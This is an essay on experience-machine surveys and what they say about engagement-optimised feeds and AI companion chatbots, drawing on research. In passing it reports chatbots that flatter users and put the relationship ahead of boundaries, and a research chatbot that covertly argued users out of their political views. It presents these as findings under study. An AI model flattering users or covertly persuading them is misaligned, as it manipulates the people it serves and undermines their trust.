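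Smith is largely right about prediction. Weijers accepts that nobody can be sure how they would react to a machine, though he thinks calm answers predict some unfamiliar choices fairly well, such as whether people would attempt a dangerous balancing stunt for $1 million. When the question is what people value, emotional distance can help or hurt. It can help by reducing fear of electrodes, which is little evidence of the value of reality. But if a mother learned that her son was part of a program, she might find out through her anguish how much his existence mattered to her, and a calm respondent never gets that information. Asking which life is better for Boris means the respondent doesn't have to predict her own reaction, but she still has to imagine what each life is like.

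Weijers also points out that a philosopher reading Nozick in an armchair no more faces a real choice than a student filling in a questionnaire does. If Smith's objection undermines the surveys, it also undermines the reactions that made the machine famous. Smith accepts that his objection extends to thought experiments about our values and characters, but not to those about, say, the nature of consciousness. He thinks Nozick's argument still works because, whatever anybody answers, a person in the machine can't act or be any particular sort of person. But a hedonist can grant this and ask why acting, rather than seeming to act, makes anyone better off. Nozick's readers were supposed to answer that question from their own reactions.

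### Hypothetical bias

Economists often ask people to value things that aren't for sale, such as a clean lake. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences. To measure it, researchers randomly assign people to an imagined or a real version of the same choice. If 40% of one group say they would give $20 to restore the lake, and 25% of the other group actually give $20, the bias is 15 percentage points.

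Researchers have several common remedies, but most of them need something that a survey about the machine can't provide.

| Remedy | In a survey about the lake | In a survey about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Warn respondents about the bias (a "cheap talk" script) | "People often say they would pay more than they really do. Please answer as if you had to pay today." | Nobody knows whether people exaggerate their willingness to enter or to refuse |
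| Ask how certain they are | Count a "yes" only if the respondent rates her certainty at 8 out of 10 or more | There are no real choices to show where the cut-off belongs |
| Make the answers count | Tell respondents, truthfully, that the council will use the results and charge every household if the project goes ahead | Nobody can build the machine |
| Carry out some of the choices | Collect the money from one respondent in ten, picked at random | The same problem, unless a smaller choice can stand in for the machine |

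Giving answers real consequences is the most attractive remedy where possible, because it gives people a reason to think about the cost before they answer. But it works only if answering honestly is in their interest. For example, a respondent who expects other people to pay for the lake can say "yes" to any price.

Imagined choices can match real ones. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared two groups choosing between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, one for real money and the other for imagined money. In the laboratory, the groups showed no significant difference in patience or in how strongly they favoured the present (p above 0.89 for both measures). This offers some reassurance about questionnaires in general, but less about experience machine surveys, because people have practice at waiting for money and none at giving up the real world.

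Attaching money doesn't always produce a better measure either. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) reports that ratings of how much people liked things predicted their choices better than the prices they were willing to pay, even when nothing depended on the ratings. So a survey that asks respondents to score two lives from 1 to 10 isn't worse just because no money depends on the answers.

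### When the chooser never learns the truth

Economists usually avoid such questions by inferring what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Suppose a woman pays an extra dollar for eggs from free-range hens. Her purchase shows that she prefers them. Now suppose the shop has been filling the boxes with eggs from caged hens, which taste the same, and she never finds out. She pays the same price and comes back every week whether the label is true or false, so we can't tell from her purchases whether the deception makes her worse off.

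If a participant openly chooses falsely labelled eggs over truthfully labelled ones, she knows what she is eating, so she doesn't have the false belief whose downside we wanted to measure. Nozick avoids this problem by having the machine make people forget that they plugged in. Without such a machine, a researcher can let one person choose for another, so that the chooser knows the truth and the recipient doesn't.

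### Real books and fake notes

The economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte built the experiment *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* on this idea. According to their plan in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), where economists record the designs of their experiments, participants make decisions for another participant called Alex. Alex will receive two economics books, *Discovering Prices* by Paul Milgrom and *Who Gets What and Why* by Al Roth. One set of the books has notes to Alex handwritten by Milgrom and Roth, and the other has fake notes. Alex prefers the set with the real notes, and the participants know this. Once he has the books, neither he nor anyone else can tell which set he received.

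Alex also gets a surprise bonus that depends on which books he receives. Participants answer twelve questions about which books they would like him to receive. In the first, the originals come with $1, and in the second, neither set comes with a bonus. In the remaining ten, the fakes come with a bonus that rises from $1 to $50. Participants answer all twelve questions twice, once for a case in which Alex will learn which books he has and once for a case in which he won't.

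Here is how an invented participant, Priya, might answer some of the questions:

| Extra money with the fakes | If Alex will know | If Alex won't know |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | Originals | Originals |
| $5 | Originals | Fakes |
| $10 | Originals | Fakes |
| $15 | Fakes | Fakes |

When Alex won't know, Priya turns down $4 on his behalf but accepts $5. Her price for reality is therefore about $4.50, which is what she thinks the originals are worth to him even though he will never feel the difference. When Alex will know, she switches between $10 and $15, or at about $12.50. The difference of roughly $8 is what she thinks his knowledge adds, including his delight at having real notes and his disappointment at having fake ones.

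These figures are rough because the steps between dollar amounts get wider as the amounts rise. Reality could account for as little as 27% of Priya's total price ($4 out of $15) or as much as 50% ($5 out of $10).

The question that adds $1 to the originals helps to identify people who are indifferent. Someone who thinks that only Alex's beliefs matter will take the dollar for him whichever books it comes with, so her price lies between minus $1 and $1. Rowland's survey could not record such a view. The list also reduces the freebie problem, in which people choose reality because it costs nothing. If Priya were 95% sure that an unnoticed fake does no harm, and thought it would otherwise be as bad for Alex as losing $12, the originals' expected advantage would be only 60 cents, and she would take the dollar that came with the fakes.

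### What the percentages show

Arrieta and Bolte report that 42% of participants see Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% as determined by his beliefs alone, and 29% as depending on both. *Gonzalo Arrieta defends his dissertation* (2024), a blog post with another version of the abstract, says the 29% see a lower but still positive effect on welfare when Alex's beliefs are fixed. The following invented prices show the three patterns.

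| View of Alex's welfare | Price if he will know | Price if he won't know | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of his beliefs | $12.50 | $12.50 | 42% |
| Depends on both | $12.50 | $4.50 | 29% |
| Depends on his beliefs alone | $12.50 | $0 | 22% |

The remaining 7% fit none of these patterns. In the first two rows combined, 71% of participants would have Alex give up money for a fact he will never discover. This is hard to reconcile with hedonism, because the money could buy him something he enjoys, while the unnoticed originals couldn't add to his enjoyment.

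The 42% is the most surprising figure and the one that most needs checking. Taken literally, it means these participants think that finding out adds nothing to the value of the originals, although most people would be pleased to learn that a famous economist had really written to them. Some may think this because they believe that getting what you want makes you better off, whether or not you notice. But a participant who missed the difference between the two cases, or didn't think it worth a second calculation, would also give the same price twice. Arrieta and Bolte seem to have seen this risk, since in August 2023 they added to their plan questions about people's reasons and human coders to judge who had understood the experiment.

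There is a different reason to doubt the 29%, which is that participants may not believe that Alex will never find out, just as readers of Nozick don't believe that the machine will never break. Priya might think that unnoticed originals are worthless but that Alex has some chance of learning the truth. This would explain her price of $4.50 only if she put that chance at 36%. That is high for something the researchers have ruled out, but a price of $1 would require only 8%.

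The participants' preferences about what Alex should receive also may not match their views about what is good for him. Some might refuse to give him forged notes because forgery is dishonest, and others might impose their own standards. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), people decided which payments others could choose between, and they often removed the options that paid less but sooner. They acted as if they wanted others to meet the standards they aspired to themselves. That risk is smaller here because Alex is known to want the originals, but nobody has asked him how much of his bonus he would give up for originals he couldn't recognise.

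On average, participants also valued accurate beliefs. The plan tests this by varying how likely Alex thinks it is that he has the originals. If being right is good for him, the originals should be worth more when he is confident he has them, because having fakes would then make him badly mistaken.

Arrieta and Bolte also planned to compare people's prices with their answers to an experience machine question. Participants imagine a machine that would give them any experience they desire without their knowing they were in it, and then answer, "Would you go into the machine?" People who charge nothing for fake notes might be more willing to enter, but neither abstract includes the result. A weak correlation would be easy to explain, since participants have to predict their own choice without being told how long they would stay or whom they would leave behind.

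Two other questions in the plan are closer to the case of the books. In one, the government taxes John $100 to help flood victims. He would gladly have given the money, but he never hears about the flood. Participants say whether he is better or worse off. In the other, someone unknowingly buys an original Andy Warhol drawing mixed in with 999 perfect copies, and participants say whether the buyer is better off than with a copy. The answers could show whether people apply the same view across different cases, without asking anyone to imagine a tank.

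The study has had several titles. Arrieta and Bolte registered it as *Red or Blue Pill?*, and Bolte's website has listed it with the subtitle "A Revealed Preferences Approach". It is described in the seminar abstract as a study of "Preferences Over Mental And External States". It doesn't appear in EconPapers' *Details about Lukas Bolte*, a list of his publications updated in November 2026. The percentages come from the abstracts, which give no sample size, so confidence intervals can't be calculated.

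Unlike an experience machine survey, the design has real stakes and doesn't require anyone to believe in science fiction, since ordinary people do own books with inscriptions they can't verify. But the stakes are real for Alex and not for the participant, who spends his money rather than her own. This makes it easier for her to put truth first.

The experiment also leaves out most of what makes the machine disturbing. Alex has real friends and a real job, and at worst he is wrong about two notes. He may not be wrong at all, since he can be unsure which set he has. A person in the machine, however, firmly believes her life is real. A price of $4.50 for a note can't be scaled up to a price for a marriage or a whole life. A participant who thinks Alex should have the truth might also still prefer a comforting illusion for herself.

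### Features people overlook and choices that feel good

A person's choice is weak evidence of how much a feature matters to her when she doesn't attend to that feature, even if she will learn the truth. Conlon (2025) studied this in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* with an induced-preference experiment, in which the researcher sets the value of each feature and so knows what people should choose. Participants responded much more to some features than to others, beyond what those values justified.

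If a feature is worth $10 to someone but she gives it only 30% of the attention it deserves, she will choose as if it were worth $3. A researcher who sees only her choices will underestimate its value by $7.

Conlon also found that telling participants about the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the information. In a vignette, repeating that the people in the machine aren't real may therefore make more respondents refuse, although it tells them nothing new and doesn't change what they value. Dwelling on the pleasures could make fewer refuse. The two lives should get about the same amount of description, and a researcher can test for this effect by giving one group an extra reminder of a fact that everyone has already read.

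People can also care about the act of choosing, as well as what they get. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, examine the problem this creates for revealed preference when choosing brings guilt, pride or anxiety. Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, make a similar point about choices that show or remind people what sort of person they are. Even well-informed choices with real stakes can therefore be a misleading measure of how good an outcome would be for someone who had no say in it.

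This could easily happen with the machine. A woman who refuses it can think of herself as someone who faces facts, and she might give up a good deal for that. Arrieta and Bolte's participants could have felt the same satisfaction when they chose the originals for Alex. To remove that satisfaction, a researcher could flip a coin to decide which books Alex gets and ask participants which result they hope for. In a survey about the experience machine, respondents could read that an accident has already settled whether a stranger spent his life in the machine, then say which outcome would be better for him.

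The economics article *How Are Preferences Revealed?* lists other conditions under which choices are a poor guide to people's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and effects that come later. A decision to enter the machine for life would meet at least three of these conditions, since it would be complex, unfamiliar and lasting. The article also suggests ways to get closer to people's real interests, such as requiring an active decision instead of accepting a default, or looking at what people choose after long experience. The second method works for breakfast cereal, which people can keep trying until they know what they like, but it would fail for Nozick's machine because even thirty years inside would not show a person what she was missing.

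## Whether the answers apply to AI systems built to hold attention

Anyone with a phone can already get engineered experience, much of it from companies that earn more when people stay longer. Social media feeds and companion chatbots, which are programs that act as a friend or partner in conversation, share only some features of Nozick's hypothetical machine. Whether survey answers about the machine apply to these products depends on what respondents were reacting to.

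| | Experience machine | Social media feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice | One, announced in advance | Many a day, mostly whether to look at the next post | Whether to open the app, reply and come back |
| Leaving | Impossible, or possible every two years | Possible at any time, though friends may stay | Possible at any time, at the cost of losing the companion |
| Share of life | All of it | Part | Part |
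| What the design serves | The user's wishes | Largely the operator's measure of engagement | Users' approval, continued use, or both |
| What the user believes | That everything is real | That real people wrote most of the posts | Usually, that she is talking to software |
| Company | Nobody real, in most versions | Real people | No other human |

Usage figures and survey answers can disagree, even if everybody is honest and nobody is confused, because they reflect different numbers of choices. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) gives average social media use as two and a half hours a day, which is over 900 hours a year. A person who spends that much time has decided about one post at a time and never about the 900 hours, whereas a person reading Nozick's story decides about a whole life at once.

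She also gives up much less than Nozick's user does. She still has her job and her sister, and she can delete the app at any time. Nozick accepted short spells in the machine, so refusing to enter it for life is weak evidence that someone would refuse an hour with the app.

Nozick's machine and a social media feed differ most in what they are designed for. The machine gives people whatever experiences they want, and in his 1989 version its operators are trustworthy. A feed selects posts by predicting behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by the chance of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. People also linger over things that upset them, so a hedonist who would gladly enter Nozick's machine has no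 reason to approve of a feed that keeps her reading by making her angry.

### Surprise and hardship in a product

Weijers made life in his machine unpredictable so that respondents wouldn't dismiss it as dull. In a feed, unpredictability can also keep people scrolling. Once the food stops, an animal that was fed after an unpredictable number of lever presses keeps pressing longer than one that was fed after every press. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. If one post in ten delights a user and she can't predict which, she has a reason to look at the next one even after nine that bored her.

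Users may enjoy a feed's unpredictability, or it may mainly give them a reason to keep scrolling. An experiment can separate these two roles by fixing the amount of use. Suppose a feed always closes after twenty minutes, and the user can see the same posts either shuffled or with the best ones first. She enjoys the surprise if she chooses the shuffled order, but if she chooses the best posts first, the surprise was mainly a reason to keep scrolling. Without an experiment like this, it is hard to tell how much of people's scrolling is due to unpredictability.

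Weijers included grief and striving in his machine, whereas a chatbot trained on users' approval may remove conflict from conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that popular chatbots try to engage, flatter or befriend people, often putting the relationship ahead of boundaries. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his brother about their mother's care can describe the quarrel to a chatbot and be told he was right, whereas a simulated brother in Weijers's machine could argue back.

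The man still has hardship in the rest of his life, and half an hour of easy sympathy from the AI system may help him face it. But the sympathy becomes a problem if it replaces the phone call to his brother. We can't predict which will happen from a survey about a machine that replaces his whole life.

### How more use can mean less satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host, who wants her to be happy, must decide whether to refill it. If he judges by what she ate, he will refill it, even though she may be hoping he takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, he could safely have assumed that she wanted more because she ate it all.

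Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While the user is interested, a post is worth *v* on average to her reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each post, she remains interested with probability *q*.

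A visit then has two phases. The first lasts until her reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and she gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, she gets nothing from the posts but keeps going for as long as they hook her. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases together gives:

- Expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
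- Expected value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected value is negative, Nora doesn't open the app. Suppose that for her, *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9.

| Chance that a post hooks her | Posts she wanted | Extra posts | Length of visit | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
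| 0.95 | None: a visit would cost her 9 | None | 0 | 0 |

As the chance of hooking Nora rises from 0 to 0.9, her visits nearly double in length but lose 90% of their value. An operator who tracks only length would think the changes were working until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with no net benefit, which for Nora happens when a visit reaches 20 posts.

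The operator could also have reached 19 posts by making the feed more interesting. If *q* rose to about 0.947 and nothing hooked Nora, she would read 19 posts and value the visit at 19 instead of 1. Someone who knows only the length of the visit can't tell which of these happened.

Content that hooks people may also be better, so it isn't always bad for them. If the value of each post to Nora were 2 + *p*, the value of a visit would rise from 10 to nearly 15 as *p* rose from 0 to about 0.68. It would then fall, reaching zero at about 0.95, when she would be reading nearly 30 posts.

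The model assumes that the operator wants users to be happy, so the problem it describes doesn't come from greed. It also assumes that Nora correctly predicts whether a visit is worthwhile. A user who predicts less accurately could keep coming back to a feed that makes her worse off. Finally, the model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which won't always be right. Someone might enjoy a lazy evening and disapprove of it only because she thinks she ought to be working.

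Nora wastes the time she spends on nine posts whether they are true or invented, and a hedonist would count that against the feed just as Nozick would. Her problem therefore has little to do with the one in Nozick's story.

### What users say about their feeds

Milli and colleagues checked whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see more like it.

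Overall, users rated the posts from the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and they rated the political posts it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking also favoured posts that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

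The audit is good evidence that what people spend time on can differ from what they say they want, at least for politics. It doesn't show that people dislike their feeds as a whole, and readers reported feeling slightly happier as well as angrier after reading the posts selected by the ranking. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They gave a quick yes or no after each of about twenty posts, which is closer to a first reaction than to a considered preference.

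Giving people what they ask for has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from the ten posts each user had rated highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but the drops in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so a real feed that ranked posts this way might do better.

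### Products that people use and wish away

Bursztyn and colleagues found a conflict that doesn't depend on impulsiveness. They asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the students to imagine that all participating students at their university, themselves included, would leave together.

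| | TikTok (371 users) | Instagram (235 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average they would *pay* for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

A student can rationally want $55 to quit a platform on her own and still wish it didn't exist. If her friends organise their evenings on TikTok, being the only one absent is worse for her than being there, but she might prefer that nobody used it at all. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked students why they used a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out, followed by entertainment, information and addiction, according to Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*. As a check, they asked other students about map apps. The value those students placed on the apps stayed large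 and positive even when everyone would lose them, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people attached to a platform may have been more likely to decline. Among those who declined the Instagram study, 39% would still have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to take part. Participants estimated the chance of reaching that threshold at about 45% on average, so most had some reason to answer seriously.

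Sixty percent of TikTok users would pay to take a four-week break from the app along with everyone at their university, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Some students may want a temporary break from it without wanting it to disappear.

The trap may also have affected one of Weijers's results. More respondents accepted his machine when they read that their family and friends had already entered machines. Like the students, some of those who accepted may have preferred that nobody had a machine. A survey can check this by asking, after the main question, whether the respondent would rather the machines had never existed.

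### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

A companion chatbot works even if none of the user's friends have one, so fear of missing out probably explains less of its use. Trials in which researchers controlled how the chatbot behaved provide more informative evidence.

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activity with a steering vector, a set of numbers that makes a chosen trait stronger or weaker. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others public policy.

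After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. On the first day, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people were finding the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. But participants with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even though they felt less understood by the chatbot as time went on.

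Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting and liking coming apart, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. They sorted participants by how each person's ratings changed:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the chatbot more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked the chatbot less over time | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Random changes in people's ratings would put about a quarter of them in each of the four categories, so we can't conclude that 23% of users become dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more and like it less. For warm versions combined with personal conversations, it was one more in every 11. The first result is borderline, since its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, but the second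 is stronger (p = 0.002).

Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose most in the last week, as the daily chats were about to end, and people can be sad on the last day of a job they have grown tired of. Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye. After a month, 44% did so. The odds were about twice those in a group who had talked to the chatbot only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% for that group, but Kirk and colleagues hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random.

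Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health after four weeks, and the interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way rules out all but very small effects. But this result compares one chatbot with another. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played daily word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats. With about 90 people in each group, the trial would often fail to detect effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

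Neither trial tested a year of unrestricted chatbot use. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service with thousands of artificial characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, and this difference was mostly associated with spending less time with others in person. The companion may have displaced human company, or people with less company may have turned to the companion. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't establish which came first. The associations were also small.

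These findings make the chatbot a poor stand-in for Nozick's machine, which never becomes less enjoyable. If the pleasure fades while the wish to continue grows, a hedonist has as much reason to worry as someone who values real friends. The trial also gives some reason for optimism. Participants gradually came to like the plainer versions, and the warmest version appealed less than a moderately warm one.

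### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many people found warmer. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the protest that followed. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user demanded "to be able to pick who I talk to". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who described the old model as a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning."

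OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days for paying users, then ended developers' access to it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger collection of posts and classified 15% as about users' experiences with GPT-4o, including companionship and loss, and another 10% as about users' rights and AI governance. Many people evidently objected to having no say, as well as to losing the model.

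The protest shows that people can become attached to a *particular* artificial companion while knowing what it is. A newer model with better test scores didn't console them. The protest looks a little like De Brigard's reversed scenario, because people had an artificial companion and didn't want to lose it. But OpenAI offered them another program, not a human friend, so their refusal doesn't show that they would choose simulated company over real company.

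Nobody knows how common such attachment was. The posts Lai studied all used a protest hashtag and came from only 381 accounts over nine days, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief or anger.

### Slow influence

People can refuse a single, announced choice, but a product they use every day might change what they want before they notice. Vlad worries that this could happen to an individual user, and Frischmann and Selinger worry that it could happen to whole generations.

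A large experiment on political persuasion suggests that slow influence can be weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

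The covert chatbot could argue only when users raised the subject, so some may have heard very little argument, but a companion's warmth is present in every message. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warm version made people about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. It may therefore be easier to gradually change how people see their companion than to change their views on economic policy. The 1-point result is still a good reason not to assume that a chatbot can change any preference just through daily contact.

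### The case for and against applying the machine

In *Does It Matter if Empathic AI Has No Empathy?* (2024), the psychologist Garriy Shteynberg and colleagues treat people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine as a reason against simulated companionship. If it would be a mistake to settle for the experience of friendship in a tank, it seems just as mistaken to settle for it on a phone, because in both cases nobody cares about the person who feels cared for.

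Some of the survey evidence suggests that people care whether an experience is real, not only how it feels. Most of Rowland's respondents preferred a real life for Boris to an equally happy machine life. Many of Arrieta and Bolte's participants gave up money on Alex's behalf so that his notes from an economist would be real, though he would never know whether they were. If real notes are worth something beyond how they feel, real affection surely is too.

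But this shows only that chatbot company lacks something, as a concert recording does, not that people shouldn't use it. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot for an hour each evening. Rowland's comparison counts against this if he has stopped visiting his daughter on Thursdays, but not if he would otherwise have watched television, since he then gives up no human company. Defenders of partial use can fairly insist that these are different choices, but they then need to know what the hour replaces, and for most users nobody knows.

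They can also point out that he knows what he is talking to. That puts him in a much better position than Nozick's user, but the knowledge may be less secure than it sounds. A user can know that chatbots are software and still half believe that his own will miss him. Kirk and colleagues' warm versions claimed to have had experiences of their own, and people who used them came to see the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, although the average participant still saw it as more of a tool.

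A more radical reply is that reality matters less than Nozick supposed. De Brigard defends this partly by pointing to people who find meaning in virtual worlds. The GPT-4o protesters are better evidence for his view in one respect, because no human was on the other side of their conversations. But people can become attached to a chatbot without judging it to be as good as a friend. Testing whether they judge it that way would require offering them a chatbot and a friend who were equally pleasant and equally available, and very few people face that choice.

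### What carries over, feature by feature

| Feature | What answers about the machine can tell us | What needs separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One choice or many | What people think of the total, if a survey states it | Whether they drift past the amount they would have chosen |
| Permanent or reversible | Very little, since many refusals may rest on permanence | How hard people find it to stop, and what they lose |
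| Total or partial | Little about an hour, more as use crowds out other people | What the time would otherwise have gone on |
| User's wishes or operator's measure | Nothing, because the story makes the machine serve the user | Whether people endorse what they see after thinking about it |
| Deceived or aware | Whether an unnoticed falsehood makes a life worse | What users really believe about their chatbot |
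| Real or simulated company | Whether people value real friends beyond the pleasure they give | Whether a chatbot adds to friendships or replaces them |
| Surprise and hardship | Whether people want them in a life | Whether surprise prolongs use, and whether easy company makes difficult company harder to bear |

The row on company applies best to AI systems built to hold attention, though much more to AI companions than to feeds, where most of the people are real. The operator's measure applies least well.

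Some answers that researchers discard from experience machine surveys are relevant to actual products. A respondent who refuses because the machine might break down, or because she doesn't trust whoever runs it, hasn't accepted the premises of Nozick's thought experiment. But if she gives the same reasons for not relying on a companion chatbot, she is describing problems that users of GPT-4o actually had.

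## A worked survey on AI companions and feeds

Suppose a woman already gets half of her company from an AI companion. Would it be good for her to let it become her main company for a year? The survey below is designed to measure how people answer this question, using methods developed for Nozick's experience machine. Nobody has run the survey, and all of its results are invented for illustration.

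A vignette suits the question partly because it would be unethical to make lonely people spend a year talking mostly to a chatbot. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a vignette experiment about AI-assisted writing, gives ethical limits as a standard reason for using vignettes, along with the ease of changing one detail at a time.

### The vignette

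> Ellen is 34 and lives alone. For two years, half of her company has come from people and half from an AI companion, a program she talks to in the evenings. She knows that it is software with no feelings. She has enjoyed both equally. Ellen's working hours are about to change, so she can't keep dividing her time equally. For the next year, she will spend six evenings a week with one kind of company and one evening with the other. Her life will be fairly happy if people are her main company (6 out of 10) and slightly happier if the companion is (7 out of 10). Her friends and family will be just as happy either way, and they will still be there after a year, when she can choose again. The firm that makes the companion has eight versions, which cost the same and keep conversations equally private. Each customer gets one at random, with equal chances. Ellen's version is like this: [three sentences,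 which vary]. Thinking only of what is good for Ellen, should she accept the companion as her main company for the year?

Respondents can answer "accept", "refuse", "it makes no difference" or "I don't know". Their answer counts as considered after they have completed the checks and had a chance to revise it.

Ellen, like Boris, is a stranger who has spent half her time with each option, but she knows what she is talking to and can change her mind after a year, which makes her more like a real user. The companion offers one extra point of happiness because respondents could otherwise choose human company for her without giving up any happiness. With the extra point, hedonism also clearly implies that Ellen should accept whichever version she has. "It makes no difference" means that the extra happiness and whatever she loses balance out.

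The vignette says that the companion has no feelings because some respondents would otherwise think it cares about Ellen. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) tested whether even a short description can affect such beliefs. Passers-by read either that a companion had a mind or that it lacked one, then talked to it for 15 minutes and judged for themselves.

### Three features that vary independently

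*Processed Empathy* (O'Driscoll and Dechant, 2026) argues that companies tune AI companions for engagement, that the resulting "frictionless" agreement leaves users less practised at handling conflict, and that an occasional, surprisingly insightful reply keeps people coming back. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment, but it suggests three features to vary in a survey.

| Feature | One wording | The other wording |
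|---|---|---|
| Challenge | "It agrees with most of what she says and asks nothing difficult of her." | "It tells her when it thinks she is wrong and sets her difficult tasks, such as learning a hard piano piece." |
| Predictability | "Its conversation is about equally good every evening." | "Some evenings it is dull and some evenings it is brilliant, and she can't tell which to expect." |
| Tuning | "The company adjusts it to make her use it more." | "The company adjusts it to help her with goals she sets, such as going to bed by eleven." |

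A companion that serves the user's goals is plausible. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who already configure chatbots to keep them disciplined.

The example tasks don't involve other people, because a companion that told Ellen to phone her brother would also give her more human company. The piano piece is real, so she can really fail at it, unlike Boris in his machine. Disagreement and difficult tasks change together, so if challenge has an effect, researchers won't be able to tell which of the two mattered.

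Two wordings for each of three features make eight versions, and each respondent reads one at random, which is called a factorial design. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) explains the method with an experiment in which 96 Californian lawyers received emails from people seeking representation. The sender's apparent race, gender and income varied, with 12 lawyers for each of the eight combinations. To find the effect of race, the researchers compared all 48 emails from senders with typically white names (18 replies) with all 48 from senders with typically black names (9 replies). They could then regroup the same 96 emails by gender or income, so each lawyer counted in all three comparisons.

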